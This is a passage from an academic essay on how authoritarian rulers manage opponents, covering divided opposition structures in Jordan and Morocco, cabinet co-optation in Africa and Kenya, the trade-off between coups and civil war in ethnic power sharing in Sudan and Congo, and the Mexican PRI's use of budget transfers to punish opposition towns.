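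McGreevy-Stafford also argues that a regime that expects to survive an uprising can let opponents speak to show its confidence, which discourages citizens from protesting. Toleration here works by influencing the public's beliefs, whereas Lust-Okar's account relies on the legal party's fear of losing its place.

The uprisings of 2011 were a harder test, because licensed and excluded opponents protested together in several countries despite the division between them. In Egypt, secular opponents and the Muslim Brotherhood had cooperated in boycotting the second round of the 2010 parliamentary election, and they kept in touch afterwards. Both took part in the protests that removed Mubarak in early 2011, so the combination of a divided structure and widespread discontent had not kept opponents from mobilising.

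Lust-Okar argues that the fear had faded. Islamists had gained more room to operate in Egypt and Morocco during the previous decade, secular politicians had come to know them, and fewer people believed that radicals could seize control of a transition. This explanation is plausible, but she offered it after the uprisings had begun. The theory would be more useful if it included a way to measure fear in advance.

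The older pattern partly held in Morocco. Leftists and members of Justice and Charity, a banned but tolerated Islamist movement, marched together in the February 20 Movement, while the main legal Islamist party, the Justice and Development Party, declined to join. The king offered constitutional reform, which persuaded much of the public that the February 20 Movement was no longer needed. He also repressed some of the protesters, which exposed the differences between the movement's leftists and Islamists, and both eventually stopped protesting.

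### Jordan after the 2025 ban

Jordan has recently moved towards a divided structure. On 23 April 2025 the government banned all Muslim Brotherhood activity, closed the group's offices and said it would confiscate its assets. A week earlier the intelligence service had reported the arrest of 16 people over an alleged plot involving rockets and drones. The BBC reported in *Jordan bans Muslim Brotherhood after arrests over attack plots* (2025) that the Brotherhood denied any involvement. Jordan's top court had already declared the group dissolved in 2020, but until the ban the authorities "turn[ed] a blind eye" (Al-Monitor, 2025).

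The government pressured the Brotherhood's political wing, the Islamic Action Front, but did not ban it. The party held 31 of the 138 seats in parliament and was the largest opposition party. Police raided its headquarters on the day the government banned the Brotherhood. In February 2026 the election commission told the party to remove the religious reference from its name, and later gave it 60 days to comply, according to Middle East Eye's *Jordan's Islamic Action Front told to drop 'religious reference' from party name*. The party refused at first, but by the end of April it had become the Ummah Party, a name that still refers to the community of Muslims.

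*Jordan's Muslim Brotherhood Wing Opts for a Cosmetic Rebrand* (2026), a brief from the hawkish American think tank FDD, suggests that the government settled for a new name because it feared a backlash if it banned the party. Another possible reason, based on Lust-Okar's theory, is that a legal party has something to lose.

The authorities have since treated the two groups differently. The newspaper Al-Manar (2026) reported that after the party changed its name, they released detained Islamists on bail and urged Brotherhood activists to move to the licensed party, though hundreds had not done so by June. Saraya News (2026) reported that in October a court sentenced seven Brotherhood leaders and activists to between six months and three years in prison over fundraising, and that they can appeal.

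The party has kept its place in parliament. One of its MPs lost his seat in July after being sentenced to two years in prison, but Jordan News' *IEC officially declares Al-Kasasbeh as replacement MP for Al-Riyati* (2026) shows that the seat passed to another candidate from the party's list. Al-Ghad (2026) reported that the party's MPs walked out in August while the chamber passed a law replacing elected governorate councils with appointed ones. In November they were considering their own candidate for speaker.

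If the theory is right, the party will continue to oppose the government in parliament but will avoid calling large protests, even if discontent grows. Discontent is already widespread. Around the 2024 election, unemployment exceeded 21 percent and only 16 percent of Jordanians had strong confidence in parliament, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The party used to coordinate demonstrations over Gaza with the Brotherhood, but it could now lose its licence for doing so. The more Brotherhood activists there are outside the party, the greater the risk that they will join any protest it calls.

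Jordan differs from Lust-Okar's typical case. The party's leader has said that most of its members are affiliated with the Brotherhood, so the party has less reason to fear that the excluded group would take a protest in an unwelcome direction. The main deterrent to protest would have to be the fear of losing its legal status. The theory may apply better to Jordan's secular parties, which once allied with the Brotherhood and now have a legal reason to keep their distance.

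An absence of protest would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because the government also represses protest directly. Stockwood (2026), in *Continued Crackdown on Civic Freedoms*, reports prison sentences and repeated bans on demonstrations in solidarity with Palestinians during 2026. The evidence would be stronger if the authorities permitted an economic protest that the Ummah Party and the secular parties could safely join without banned activists, but these parties stayed away when such activists were likely to appear.

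## Cabinet posts for individual opposition politicians

Jordan's government bargained with the Islamic Action Front as a party, but a president can also offer a ministry to a single opposition politician. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021) argue in *Democratic Subversion* that such appointments help the president mainly by dividing the rest of the opposition, and less by winning over the appointee's voters. If a president has a record of appointing opponents, each of them has a reason to run for president separately, show how many votes they can attract, and bargain for a post after losing. Opponents who might have united behind one candidate then split the vote.

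The argument applies wherever parties are allowed to compete but the incumbent would start well ahead even in a clean election. Because the tactic is legal and needs no violence, Arriola and colleagues expect both autocrats and presidents in democracies to use it.

A ministry is especially valuable to opposition politicians in Africa, who usually have to finance their own campaigns. Ministers can steer contracts, jobs and public works towards their supporters. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi won re-election in 1997 with only 40 percent of the vote, and in 2001 he brought the opposition party leader Raila Odinga into the cabinet. Before the appointment, Odinga's party gave a little over $3,000 a month to projects at harambees, rallies that Kenyan politicians used to build support. In the fifteen months afterwards, it gave more than $5,500 a month.

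### How one post can split an alliance

Arriola and colleagues model a series of elections between an incumbent and two opposition politicians. Before each election, the two either unite behind one of them, the leader, or run separately. If a united opposition wins, the leader takes office and gives the junior partner a cabinet post. Winning office is worth *R*, and a post is worth a smaller amount, *u*. An incumbent who gives a post to an opponent loses *d* for passing over someone in the ruling party. The incumbent has at least an even chance of winning against a united opposition and a better chance against a split one.

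This simplified example uses a single election and invented numbers. The incumbent has a 60 percent chance of winning against a united opposition and an 85 percent chance against a split one. *R* is 4 and *u* is 1. If the opposition splits, each of its two candidates has a 7.5 percent chance of winning and, after a win, would give the other nothing.

| Junior partner's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
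|---|---|---|
| Unite | 40% of 1 | 0.40 |
| Run alone, with no post on offer | 7.5% of 4 | 0.30 |
| Run alone, if the incumbent gives the post to one of the two losers at random | 7.5% of 4, plus half of 85% of 1 | 0.725 |

The junior partner unites with the opposition leader if the incumbent appoints only loyalists to the cabinet, but runs alone if the incumbent appoints opponents. This split raises the incumbent's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, even if the new minister's voters never support the government. The opposition leader would still prefer to unite, since a 40 percent chance of office is worth 1.6, but a single defection breaks the alliance.

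The leader might try to outbid the incumbent. In this example, promising the junior partner benefits worth 1.9 instead of 1 would make uniting worth 0.76 and still leave the leader better off than in a split. The model excludes such offers by fixing the junior partner's reward at one post. But it also assumes that a victorious leader keeps the promise of a post, at least in the first term. In practice the leader may not keep it, which is another commitment problem, so alliances may be harder to form than the model implies.

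The incumbent's promise has a similar weakness, because once the votes are in, the incumbent loses *d* and gains nothing by giving a post to a loser. If there were never another election, no incumbent would do it, so opponents wouldn't believe the promise. With repeated elections, opponents can see whom the incumbent appointed last time and punish a broken promise by uniting at the next election.

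### Why weak incumbents use the tactic more

If the illustration is extended over many elections, with *d* equal to 1, an incumbent gains more by always appointing an opponent than by never doing so. An incumbent who never appoints opponents, and so always faces a united opposition, receives 4 a term and serves 2.5 terms on average (1 ÷ 0.40), for a total of 10. An incumbent who always appoints one receives only 3 a term but serves 6.7 terms on average (1 ÷ 0.15), for a total of 20.

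If the incumbent is strong enough to win 82 percent of the time even against a united opposition, keeping the post within the ruling party gives 5.6 terms worth 4 each, or about 22. Sharing the post still gives 20, so a strong incumbent does better by keeping it.

Arriola and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. They find two equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which nobody gains by acting differently. In the first, which exists if the incumbent is weak, the incumbent always appoints opponents and the opposition always splits. In the second, which exists if the incumbent is strong, the incumbent never appoints opponents and the opposition always unites. Both results assume that *d* is small enough relative to *u*.

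The prediction that opponents will unite against a strong incumbent is less convincing. Arriola and colleagues note that in a single election, the junior partner runs alone if the incumbent is likely enough to win anyway. With the 82 percent figure above, uniting is worth 0.18 to the junior partner and running alone is worth 0.30. A dominant ruler may therefore face a divided opposition without giving opponents anything.

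How much resistance a leader faces for passing over loyalists depends partly on the ruling party. If the party has firm rules and some independence from the leader, its members can block appointments that take jobs from them. In Senegal, ruling-party figures stopped President Abdou Diouf from giving the opposition leader Abdoulaye Wade the first post Diouf had in mind, because they thought it too powerful. Parties that came to power through liberation wars also appoint fewer opponents.

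### Evidence from African elections

Arriola and colleagues tested the argument on presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016. In 62 percent of cases, the incumbent had appointed at least one opposition politician to the cabinet in the years before the election. These incumbents faced 3.9 more presidential candidates than other incumbents, or 1.9 more after controls for party strength, electoral rules, ethnic diversity, wealth and other differences between countries. Arriola and colleagues summarise the effect as at least two more candidates, which is substantial when the average election had 8.6.

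Including the number of candidates at the previous election made no substantive difference to the result. This check matters because presidents in countries with many small parties might have more opponents to appoint. The pattern also held when Arriola and colleagues counted only candidates with at least 0.5 or 1 percent of the vote. The number of candidates is still a rough measure of division, because an opposition with ten candidates is close to united if one of them wins nearly all its votes.

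Weaker incumbents also gave the opposition a larger share of cabinet seats, as predicted. Presidents re-elected with about 60 percent of the vote gave it roughly 25 percent of the seats, compared with 15 percent for those who won about 80 percent. The presidents rarely needed these appointments to pass laws, since 85 percent of the incumbents in the study already had a legislative majority.

Among incumbents who won less than 61 percent of the first-round vote, those who appointed opponents to the cabinet were more likely to be re-elected. This is the most direct evidence that these appointments keep rulers in office. But it is less secure than the finding on candidates, because past appointments may have affected the vote share that Arriola and colleagues used to identify weak incumbents.

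The tactic's benefit is less obvious where a candidate needs a majority to avoid a runoff. Splitting the opposition's votes doesn't raise the incumbent's own share above 50 percent, and a runoff gives opponents a single candidate to support. Under these rules, the opposition won 7 percent of elections decided in the first round and 54 percent of those that went to a second. Incumbents who won in the second round had faced an average of 12.8 candidates in the first, compared with 8.6 for those who lost. This suggests that a crowded first round makes it harder for the opposition to regroup, though the number of runoffs is small.

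Cameroon's opposition became more fragmented under President Paul Biya. He won the 1992 election with 40 percent of the vote, then appointed eight opposition members to the cabinet, and he continued to appoint opponents after later elections. The number of opposition candidates rose from five in 1992 to 22 in 2011, while the median opposition candidate's share of the vote fell from 4 percent to less than 1 percent. Biya could also outspend his rivals and use force against them, so we can't attribute his survival to the appointments alone.

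### Ministers who run against the president

A cabinet post can make an opponent more dangerous, because it brings public standing as well as money. In Senegal, Abdoulaye Wade served in President Abdou Diouf's cabinet and then defeated him in the 2000 presidential election. In Benin, Bruno Amoussou was a minister when he ran against President Mathieu Kérékou in 2001. He came fourth out of 17 candidates, and Kérékou reappointed him.

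Arriola and colleagues suggest that presidents may prefer weaker opponents because they ask for less and pose less of a threat. Buckles found that a party's size had little influence on whether it received a ministry in 20 African non-democracies from 1990 to 2014. In 1997, for example, President Omar Bongo of Gabon appointed as his vice president the leader of a party with 0.8 percent of the seats. Such a party brings the ruler few votes, but appointing its leader shows other politicians that posts are available.

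### Who refuses a post

Some opponents refuse posts, although the model assumes that they will accept one if they get the chance. The Social Democratic Front, the largest opposition party in Cameroon, repeatedly refused significant ministries from Biya. In Algeria, the Socialist Forces Front and the Workers' Party both turned down several posts from President Abdelaziz Bouteflika.

Opposition leaders who accept cabinet posts can lose their party's support, as Buckles's argument about activists implies. After Togo's 2010 presidential election, which opposition supporters said was rigged, the opposition leader Gilchrist Olympio accepted several cabinet posts for his party. Thousands of its members protested against him, and the party expelled him.

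In Buckles's model, φ is the strength of a party's activist base, from 0 to 1. Activists help a party withstand repression, so a leader who fights the regime survives politically with probability φ. They also desert a leader who joins the government, who survives with probability 1 − φ. Let *v* be the share of the spoils of office that the leader could win by protesting, after costs, and let δ be how much the leader values the next period relative to this one. The smallest share the leader will accept from the ruler is

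*x* = *v*(1 − δ + δφ) / (1 − δφ).

Suppose *v* is 0.5 and δ is 0.8. A leader with few activists (φ = 0.1) will accept 15 percent of the spoils, and one with a moderate base (φ = 0.5) will want half. The stronger the base, the more the leader demands, and if φ is above 0.75, the leader wants more than the ruler has and can't be co-opted. This result depends on Buckles's assumption that activists resent any deal that leaves the ruler in power. Activists who cared more about a particular policy might support a deal that delivered it.

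Buckles's data support the main prediction. Parties with strong organisations and several senior leaders were less likely to accept ministries. The role of rival leaders is less clear. A rival can lead a revolt against a co-opted leader, but has little reason to try if the activists are weak. In the published version of the model, *Internal Opposition Dynamics and Restraints on Authoritarian Control* (Buckles 2017), strong activists prevent deals most effectively in parties with a single leader, but in the data, the parties that resisted most had both a strong base and rival leaders.

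*Party Organizations and the Dynamics of Autocratic Rule* (Kavasoglu 2022) used expert ratings of 316 opposition parties in 63 electoral autocracies between 1970 and 2019. It found that rulers were less likely to co-opt parties that had many local branches, active members and ties to groups such as unions and churches. They were also less likely to co-opt parties whose leaders shared decisions with lower ranks. Both patterns were stronger when the party was ideologically far from the ruling party.

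Kavasoglu's reasons differ somewhat from Buckles's. Leaders of well-organised parties ask for more because they have a better chance of winning concessions or power without the ruler's help, and leaders who need their colleagues' approval are less free to make a deal. The finding covers more than cabinet posts, because Kavasoglu also counted a party as co-opted if it joined the ruler's electoral coalition, informally backed the ruler's campaign or supported most government policies.

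In both studies, it is hard to tell whether a politician outside the cabinet refused a post or was never offered one, because lists of ministers record only those who accepted. Buckles used a statistical method designed to separate offers from acceptances, but it has to infer the offers. The cases in Cameroon, Algeria and Togo are therefore important evidence that organised parties refuse posts, or punish leaders who accept them.

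Offering cabinet posts can still work when one party refuses them. The Social Democratic Front stayed out of Biya's government, but enough other politicians were willing to join that the number of candidates kept growing.

### Kenya's "broad-based government"

A recent Kenyan case fits the theory only partly. In 2024, after mass protests against tax rises, President William Ruto gave ministries to politicians from the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM). The party's leader, Raila Odinga, whom Moi had appointed in 2001, had run against Ruto in 2022. Odinga has since died, and his brother Oburu Oginga now leads the party.

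At a retreat in August 2026, Oginga defended the arrangement by arguing that ODM had more representation in government than under Odinga's 2018 pact with the previous president (allAfrica, *Ruto, Oburu Defend Broad-Based Govt As Uda, ODM Unity Takes Centre Stage*, 2026). The two sides also set up teams to negotiate a joint manifesto and a power-sharing framework for the 2027 election (Gitonga, *Ruto, Oburu agree on team to negotiate coalition agreement and power-sharing framework*).

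In Arriola and colleagues' model, ODM would run its own candidate and bargain afterwards. Instead it is negotiating as a party before the election, and its voters are much of what Ruto stands to gain. The appointments could still split the rest of the opposition if other politicians conclude that Ruto will offer them posts after 2027. ODM members who dislike the deal could also run their own candidates.

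It isn't clear how likely such a revolt is. allAfrica's *52% of Kenyans Oppose Ruto's Broad-Based Govt, TIFA Survey Shows* (2026) reports a July poll in which 52 percent of Kenyans opposed the arrangement and 30 percent supported it, but the poll covers the whole public, not ODM's activists specifically. The August 2027 election will be a better test of the theory. If Ruto's opponents unite behind one candidate despite his record of appointing rivals, that will count against it. Several separate candidacies would fit the theory, though personal rivalries could also produce them.

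## Sharing cabinet posts among ethnic groups

When President Ruto brought ODM into Kenya's cabinet, he gained ministers with a following among the Luo, one of the country's larger ethnic groups. Many African presidents choose ministers partly for such ties. A minister from another group brings contacts in places where the state has few officials, and gives people there a reason not to rebel. The minister also works in the capital, close to the president and the army.

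In *The Enemy Within* (2011), the political scientist Philip Roessler argues that rulers in weak states face a trade-off between the risk of a coup and the risk of civil war. Excluding a rival group makes a coup by its leaders less likely but a civil war more likely. Roessler uses this trade-off to explain why rulers exclude groups that are capable of fighting back.

### Why a ruler may choose war

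A president whose support comes from the north of a country may face a rival whose support comes from the south. Outside the government, the rival can raise a rebellion, but the rebels must find weapons and fight their way to the capital. As a minister, the rival can get to know officers, place friends in the security services and perhaps seize power in a night.

The president could offer the south a fair share of power in return for loyalty, but neither side can be sure the other will keep the bargain. Each puts trusted people in the army for protection, which looks to the other like preparation for a coup. Whoever strikes first has an advantage, so even leaders who would prefer to keep sharing power may purge their partners or plot against them. Cullen Hendrix, describing Roessler's argument, adds that bringing in another group leaves less for the ruler's existing partners, who may then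 plot as well.

In an invented example, control of the state is worth 10 and any fighting destroys 1. A southern rebellion has a 40 percent chance of success, so the south expects 3.6 from it (40 percent of 9) and the president expects 5.4. Both would do better by avoiding war and splitting the 10, with 6 for the president and 4 for the south. But once southerners are in the cabinet, a coup has a 60 percent chance of success and is worth 5.4 to them. The president would have to give them at least that much to keep them loyal, leaving at most 4.6. The president therefore expects more from fighting a rebellion (5.4) than from sharing power (4.6), despite a 40 percent risk of losing office.

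This is a commitment problem on the opposition's side. The south would be better off if it could commit to accepting 4 and never using its new position to demand more. In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) uses a formal model to conclude that a ruler may knowingly provoke a revolt to avoid strengthening an opponent.

The ruler in Paine's model wants the largest possible lifetime income and will risk losing office to get it. A president who cared only about staying in office would pay the south its 5.4. Roessler assumes that rulers put survival first, so his explanation works only if they believe that a coup might follow however much they pay, and would be more dangerous than a rebellion. Mutual suspicion inside the government can produce that belief.

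Rulers can also hand out benefits without sharing power. Saudi Arabia's king responded to the protests of 2011 with large public spending. But in Paine's model, opponents who are dangerous only occasionally expect the money to stop when the danger passes. A lasting share of power would reassure them but also make them stronger.

Excluding an ethnic group makes rebellion more likely and also weakens the government's defences against it. Ministers and officials who leave take their local contacts with them, and the government loses people who could have warned it about a revolt or talked others out of joining. Jonathan Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) adds that leaders who fear coups build up the forces that protect them in the capital and neglect the regular army, which has to fight rebels.

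### What happens after a purge

Roessler tested the argument in sub-Saharan Africa using the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, in which country experts judge how much access each politically relevant ethnic group had to central government in each year. He added his own data on the ethnicity of people who took part in coups and rebellions. He could then compare groups that had a share of power in a given year with groups that did not, and see whether their members tried to take power from inside or outside the government.

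The results fit the trade-off, since groups outside the government posed less risk of a coup and more risk of civil war. Rulers were also significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in the government. In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and members of their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had held power at the top of the regime.

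Former allies are dangerous to rulers because they have already helped to overthrow one government and often still have their own soldiers. The finding that rulers exclude them suggests that prejudice is not the main motive, since we would not expect prejudice to make rulers single out the people they had just fought beside.

The sixteenfold increase is harder to interpret because the actual risk depends on how often included groups rebel. If their chance of rebelling over three years were 1 in 500, the increase would raise it to about 3 percent, but if it were 1 in 50, the increase would raise it to 32 percent. The ratio may also overstate the effect of the purge itself, since rulers probably purge allies when relations have already broken down, and some of those allies would have fought anyway.

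A ruler who excludes an ethnic group to prevent a coup may still face one from officers outside that group if civil war follows. Civil war gives the army more weapons and new grievances, and Bell and Sudduth (2017) found that coup attempts were about 82 percent more likely during civil wars than in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of all coup attempts since 1950 took place during civil wars.

### Sudan and Congo

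In Sudan, a quarrel among allies became a regional war. Omar al-Bashir, an army officer, seized power in 1989 with the help of an Islamist movement led by Hassan al-Turabi. By 1999 Bashir and his vice president, Ali Osman Taha, feared that Turabi's network would take over the government. That December Bashir dissolved parliament, where Turabi was speaker, and the movement split largely along ethnic and regional lines. Many Islamists from Darfur, in the west, sided with Turabi.

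War broke out in Darfur in 2003. Roessler (2016), in *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, argues that the split had left the government without the local allies it needed to prevent the war. A decade earlier, Darfuri Islamists had helped the government stop a smaller rebellion. Some of them now opposed it, including Khalil Ibrahim, a former regional minister who led one of the two main rebel groups.

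The government armed militias that attacked whole villages. Selective repression requires knowing whom to arrest, and the purge had removed many of the people who could have told the government. In the doctoral dissertation *Risking War*, Roessler similarly found that the risk of civil war in African countries rose significantly in the five years after a crisis within the regime, often when the government turned to indiscriminate violence.

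Bashir stayed in power for sixteen years after the war began, so the exchange arguably served him well. But it did not keep the fighting far away. In 2008, Ibrahim's forces attacked Omdurman, across the river from the presidential palace. Bashir's own generals removed him in 2019 during mass protests. Four years later, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that grew out of the Darfur militias, went to war with the army in the capital.

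In Congo, Laurent Kabila came to power in May 1997 at the head of a rebellion that relied on Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi fighters. A Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, became chief of staff of his army. Fearing a coup, Kabila dismissed Kabarebe in July 1998 and ordered the Rwandan soldiers to leave. Within days his former allies started a rebellion in the east. They flew troops across the country and nearly captured Kinshasa before Angola and Zimbabwe intervened on Kabila's side. One of Kabila's bodyguards shot him dead in 2001, and the war lasted until 2003.

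Darfur and Congo don't support the theory equally. Roessler developed his hypotheses from interviews about Darfur, so Darfur can't also serve as an independent test of them. He chose Congo after the statistical analysis, as a typical case of a failed bargain between former conspirators, and interviewed members of all the main factions to see whether economic motives explained the war better. But the most powerful ally Kabila expelled was a foreign army with a base across the border, and few purged ministers have anything comparable.

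### Why most cabinets include many groups

African cabinets are large and ethnically diverse, so not every ruler can have faced this dilemma and resolved it as Bashir and Kabila did. Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015), in *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, collected data on the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence and found that ruling coalitions were surprisingly large. Ethnic groups received posts roughly in proportion to their share of the population. The most powerful ministries were also shared this way, so rulers weren't giving other groups only minor posts.

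Francois and colleagues explain this with the same two threats that Roessler uses, revolution by outsiders and coups by insiders. Unlike Roessler, they argue that leaders usually respond to the threat from outsiders by bringing other groups into government.

*Patronage and Political Stability in Africa* (Arriola 2009) found that African leaders who expanded their cabinets were less likely to lose power in a coup, which also casts doubt on the idea that a broad government is dangerous. But the number of ministers is an imprecise measure of ethnic inclusion. A president can satisfy existing allies by giving them ten new ministries, without admitting any rival group. Arriola's result therefore supports patronage as a defence against coups more clearly than it supports sharing power between groups.

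Proportional cabinets and deadly purges can coexist partly because purges are rare. If a president drives out a group that makes up 4 percent of the population, the cabinet still looks almost proportional, even if that group then goes to war. According to the University of Rochester, nearly 80 percent of Africa's major ethnic groups have never taken part in a civil war.

Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that stable power sharing emerges only if the ruler's group and the rival group could each recapture the capital after being thrown out of government. Excluding such a strong rival is too dangerous for the ruler, and the rival is discouraged from attempting a coup because the group it overthrew might soon return.

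An extension of the earlier example shows why both groups need to be strong. A strong rival's rebellion has a 40 percent chance of success, as before, and a weak rival's has a 10 percent chance. A coup from inside the cabinet still succeeds 60 percent of the time, but a strong ruling group would reverse half of the successful coups, so only 30 percent would succeed permanently. The ruler has to offer an included rival as much as it could expect to gain from a coup or a rebellion, whichever is worth more.

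| Ruling group | Rival group | Ruler's value if it excludes the rival | Ruler's value if it shares power | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 8.1 | 4.6 | Exclude |
| Weak | Strong | 5.4 | 4.6 | Exclude |
| Strong | Weak | 8.1 | 7.3 | Exclude |
| Strong | Strong | 5.4 | 6.4 | Share |

In the last row, the rival could expect 2.7 from a coup and 3.6 from a rebellion, so giving it 3.6 is enough to keep it loyal. The pattern depends on the numbers chosen. If a coup against a weak ruling group succeeded only half the time, sharing power with a strong rival would be worth 5.5 to the ruler, slightly more than excluding it.

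Sharing power in this way prevents civil war but doesn't remove the danger of coups. Roessler and Ohls say the ruler reluctantly accepts the risk of a coup because the alternative is worse. Benin may be an example, since it had several coups after independence but no civil war.

This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute. A researcher can explain an inclusive cabinet by saying that both groups were strong, and a purge by saying that one of them was weak. The theory is informative only if researchers measure each group's strength before they look at how the ruler treated it. A group's size and its distance from the capital are suitable measures because neither changes much when a president reshuffles the cabinet.

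### Whether ministers have power

The evidence on both sides depends on what counts as including a group. Francois and colleagues count ministers by ethnicity, which is fairly objective but treats all ministers as representatives of their ethnic group, even though a president can appoint a southerner whom no southern leader trusts. The experts behind the Ethnic Power Relations data are supposed to notice such cases, but they rely on judgement, and those who know that a group later rebelled may be more inclined to describe it as excluded beforehand.

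An ethnic group may also contain factions with very different access to power. Bashir's dispute with Turabi began inside a religious movement whose members came from many groups, and several ethnic groups in Darfur were on different sides in the war. Data with one score per group can miss a purge that removes a faction but leaves its rivals from the same group, or even some of its members' relatives, in office.

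Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing power from sharing its rewards. By their definition, a ruler shares power only if the other side gains some means of punishing the ruler for breaking the deal. A minister who has a salary and a car but no influence over soldiers shares only the rewards. Such a minister is little use in a coup, so the appointment need not involve Roessler's trade-off. A ruler could give each ethnic group a proportional share of cabinet posts while filling the presidential guard with relatives.

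When rulers share cabinet posts, control of the armed forces matters most. Paine notes that African leaders often keep the defence ministry for themselves or give it to members of their own party. Chad shows the risk of giving it to a rival. In a 1979 peace agreement, the three main warring factions divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among themselves and promised to merge their armies. But before the armies could merge, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, turned his troops on the government, and he won in 1982.

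Some governments may still give defence posts to other groups. In the talk *Minority Presidents, Coups, Civil Wars and Patronage in Africa* (UC Irvine, 2024), the researcher Manda argues that presidents from ethnic minorities favour their own group in the cabinet as a whole, but less so in agriculture, finance and defence, where favouritism is easier to see. Manda also argues that these presidents face as many coup attempts as presidents from the largest group but survive more of them, in exchange for a higher risk of civil war. This is the trade-off that Roessler describes, although it is unclear who commanded the troops under those defence ministers.

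A deal can sometimes last longer if it gives opponents real power, because the ruler's promises are then harder to break. Paine shows that opponents may be more willing to make a deal that leaves them strong enough to defend their gains. But the ruler may refuse to give them that much strength, and if they get it, they may use it to attack.

### Other reasons for exclusion

A government that believes the state belongs to one nation may exclude other groups even if they pose no threat of a coup. This kind of nationalism could explain why some groups never enter the cabinet. It explains less well why a ruler would govern with another group for years and then expel it, as happened in Roessler's main cases.

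History may also determine which groups can stage coups. Paine's earlier *Ethnic Violence in Africa* (2019) argues that groups that had their own state before colonial rule often had advantages that helped them reach the centre of power after independence. He expects these groups to be associated with coups, and other groups in the same countries to fight more civil wars because insecure leaders shut them out. He keeps Roessler's trade-off but traces it to precolonial states. If he is right, part of the apparent effect of exclusion is due to older inequalities between groups, which also made exclusion more likely.

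*Do inclusive elite bargains matter*, a discussion paper on civil war in sub-Saharan Africa, places more weight on organisation. It argues that countries avoided civil war when their ruling parties built and maintained agreements among the leaders of a divided society. A party that decides promotions by known rules might ease the suspicion between partners that Roessler describes. But parties may have been able to build such agreements only where the groups were already evenly balanced.

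*Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict* challenges Roessler's theory most directly, using Ethnic Power Relations data for 137 states between 1946 and 2013. It argues that leaders who are unsure how dangerous other groups are will form larger coalitions to avoid war, whereas the suspicion in Roessler's theory should lead to smaller ones. In the paper's model, war comes mainly from uncertainty about how many radicals each group contains. When a group's leader joins the cabinet, its radicals may refuse to follow and keep fighting. Sharing power with the leaders of violent factions lowers the risk of rebellion, although the risk of coups remains.

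The two accounts largely agree on the consequences of inclusion but disagree about how rulers usually respond. This dispute is difficult to settle because rulers choose their partners, like their legislatures, based partly on the danger they face. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models this reverse causation. Roessler's findings on purged allies suggest that rulers shut out dangerous groups, which would make sharing power look more peaceful than it is. In the theory he developed with Ohls, rulers share power with strong rivals, which would make it look less peaceful than it is.

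## Patronage and punishment under Mexico's ruling party

Mexico's leaders in the 1920s distrusted one another much as Bashir and Kabila distrusted their allies. The revolution had left several of them with private armies, and violence often settled presidential elections. In 1928 an assassin killed Álvaro Obregón, who had changed the constitution so he could return to the presidency. The next year the surviving leaders founded a party to divide public offices among themselves without fighting. It took the name Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1946 and held the presidency until 2000.

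The PRI is the best-known example of a hegemonic party, a ruling party that wins by large margins for decades even though other parties can legally compete. Kenneth Greene's *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) records that the party won every governorship until 1989 and kept its majority in Congress until 1997. Opposition parties could register and run candidates, but under rules the government controlled.

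Magaloni's *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) describes the party as a pact to stop any one leader from keeping everything. Presidents served a single six-year term. The party gave lower offices to politicians who filled rallies, brought voters to the polls and kept their districts calm, so ambitious people had a reason to work for the party and want it to last.

### Why a bare majority was not enough

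A party that shares out offices always disappoints someone, and a disappointed governor might leave and run against it. Magaloni argues that the PRI held regular elections partly to publicise its strength and so discourage such splits.

Votes beyond those the PRI needs to win an election help keep its politicians from leaving, because a defector then has to win over more PRI voters. If the PRI would beat the opposition by 55 percent to 45, a governor who defects and leads a united opposition needs to bring along just over 5 points of the vote, or about one PRI voter in eleven. If the PRI would win by 85 to 15, the governor needs more than 35 points, or about two PRI voters in five.

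This resembles Egorov and Sonin's explanation of sham elections, except that the audience is the party's own politicians instead of potential protesters. It also gives the party a reason to seek real votes, because insiders who helped invent a result would learn little from it.

When politicians did leave the ruling party, the government may have responded by spending more on voters. Using data on Mexican states, Atilano Robles (2022) argues that autocrats raise social spending after a split to keep defectors from winning over the public, and that this is less risky than repressing the defectors.

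### Voting for a party one dislikes

Many Mexicans who disliked the PRI voted for it anyway. *Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2003) attributes this to the central government's control over local budgets, which let the party reward towns that supported it and cut funds to those that did not. The paper calls the system brilliant because it made citizens help maintain it, and tragic because they were maintaining a corrupt and inefficient government.

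Suppose a town's public works are worth 10 to a voter under a PRI mayor and 2 under an opposition mayor. The voter prefers the opposition, and values having it in office at 5. A PRI victory is worth 10 to the voter and an opposition victory 7 (2 + 5), so the voter supports the PRI. If a fixed formula gave the town the same funding whichever party won, an opposition victory would be worth 15 (10 + 5), and the voter would support the opposition.

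The party can cut funding to a town that elects the opposition without knowing how any individual voted, because it can see which party won the town. The punishment also costs the party little, since it can spend the money elsewhere. But the threat of losing funds applies most clearly to a voter whose choice decides the local election. Other voters can't change the town's budget, so the threat influences them only if they act as though their votes mattered.

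Even if most people in every town prefer the opposition, every town may keep electing the PRI. If only one town elects the opposition, it loses its funds and the PRI still governs nationally. Removing the PRI would require voters in a majority of districts to switch together, and none of them wants to switch first.

The threat works best when towns have little money of their own. Local governments received an average of 80 percent of their funds from higher levels of government, according to the Hoover Institution. The states had also come to depend on money from the central government. *The Performance and Stability of Federalism, Mexican Style* (Weingast 2003) reports that the states' own taxes fell from 45 percent of their revenue in 1970–72 to 3 percent in 1981–94, after the central government offered them larger transfers in return for their taxing powers.

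Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues tested the argument on 1,840 of Mexico's 2,417 municipalities in 1997. They estimated that municipalities run by the PRI received 132 pesos per person, compared with 106 for those run by the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) and 95 for those run by the right-wing National Action Party (PAN).

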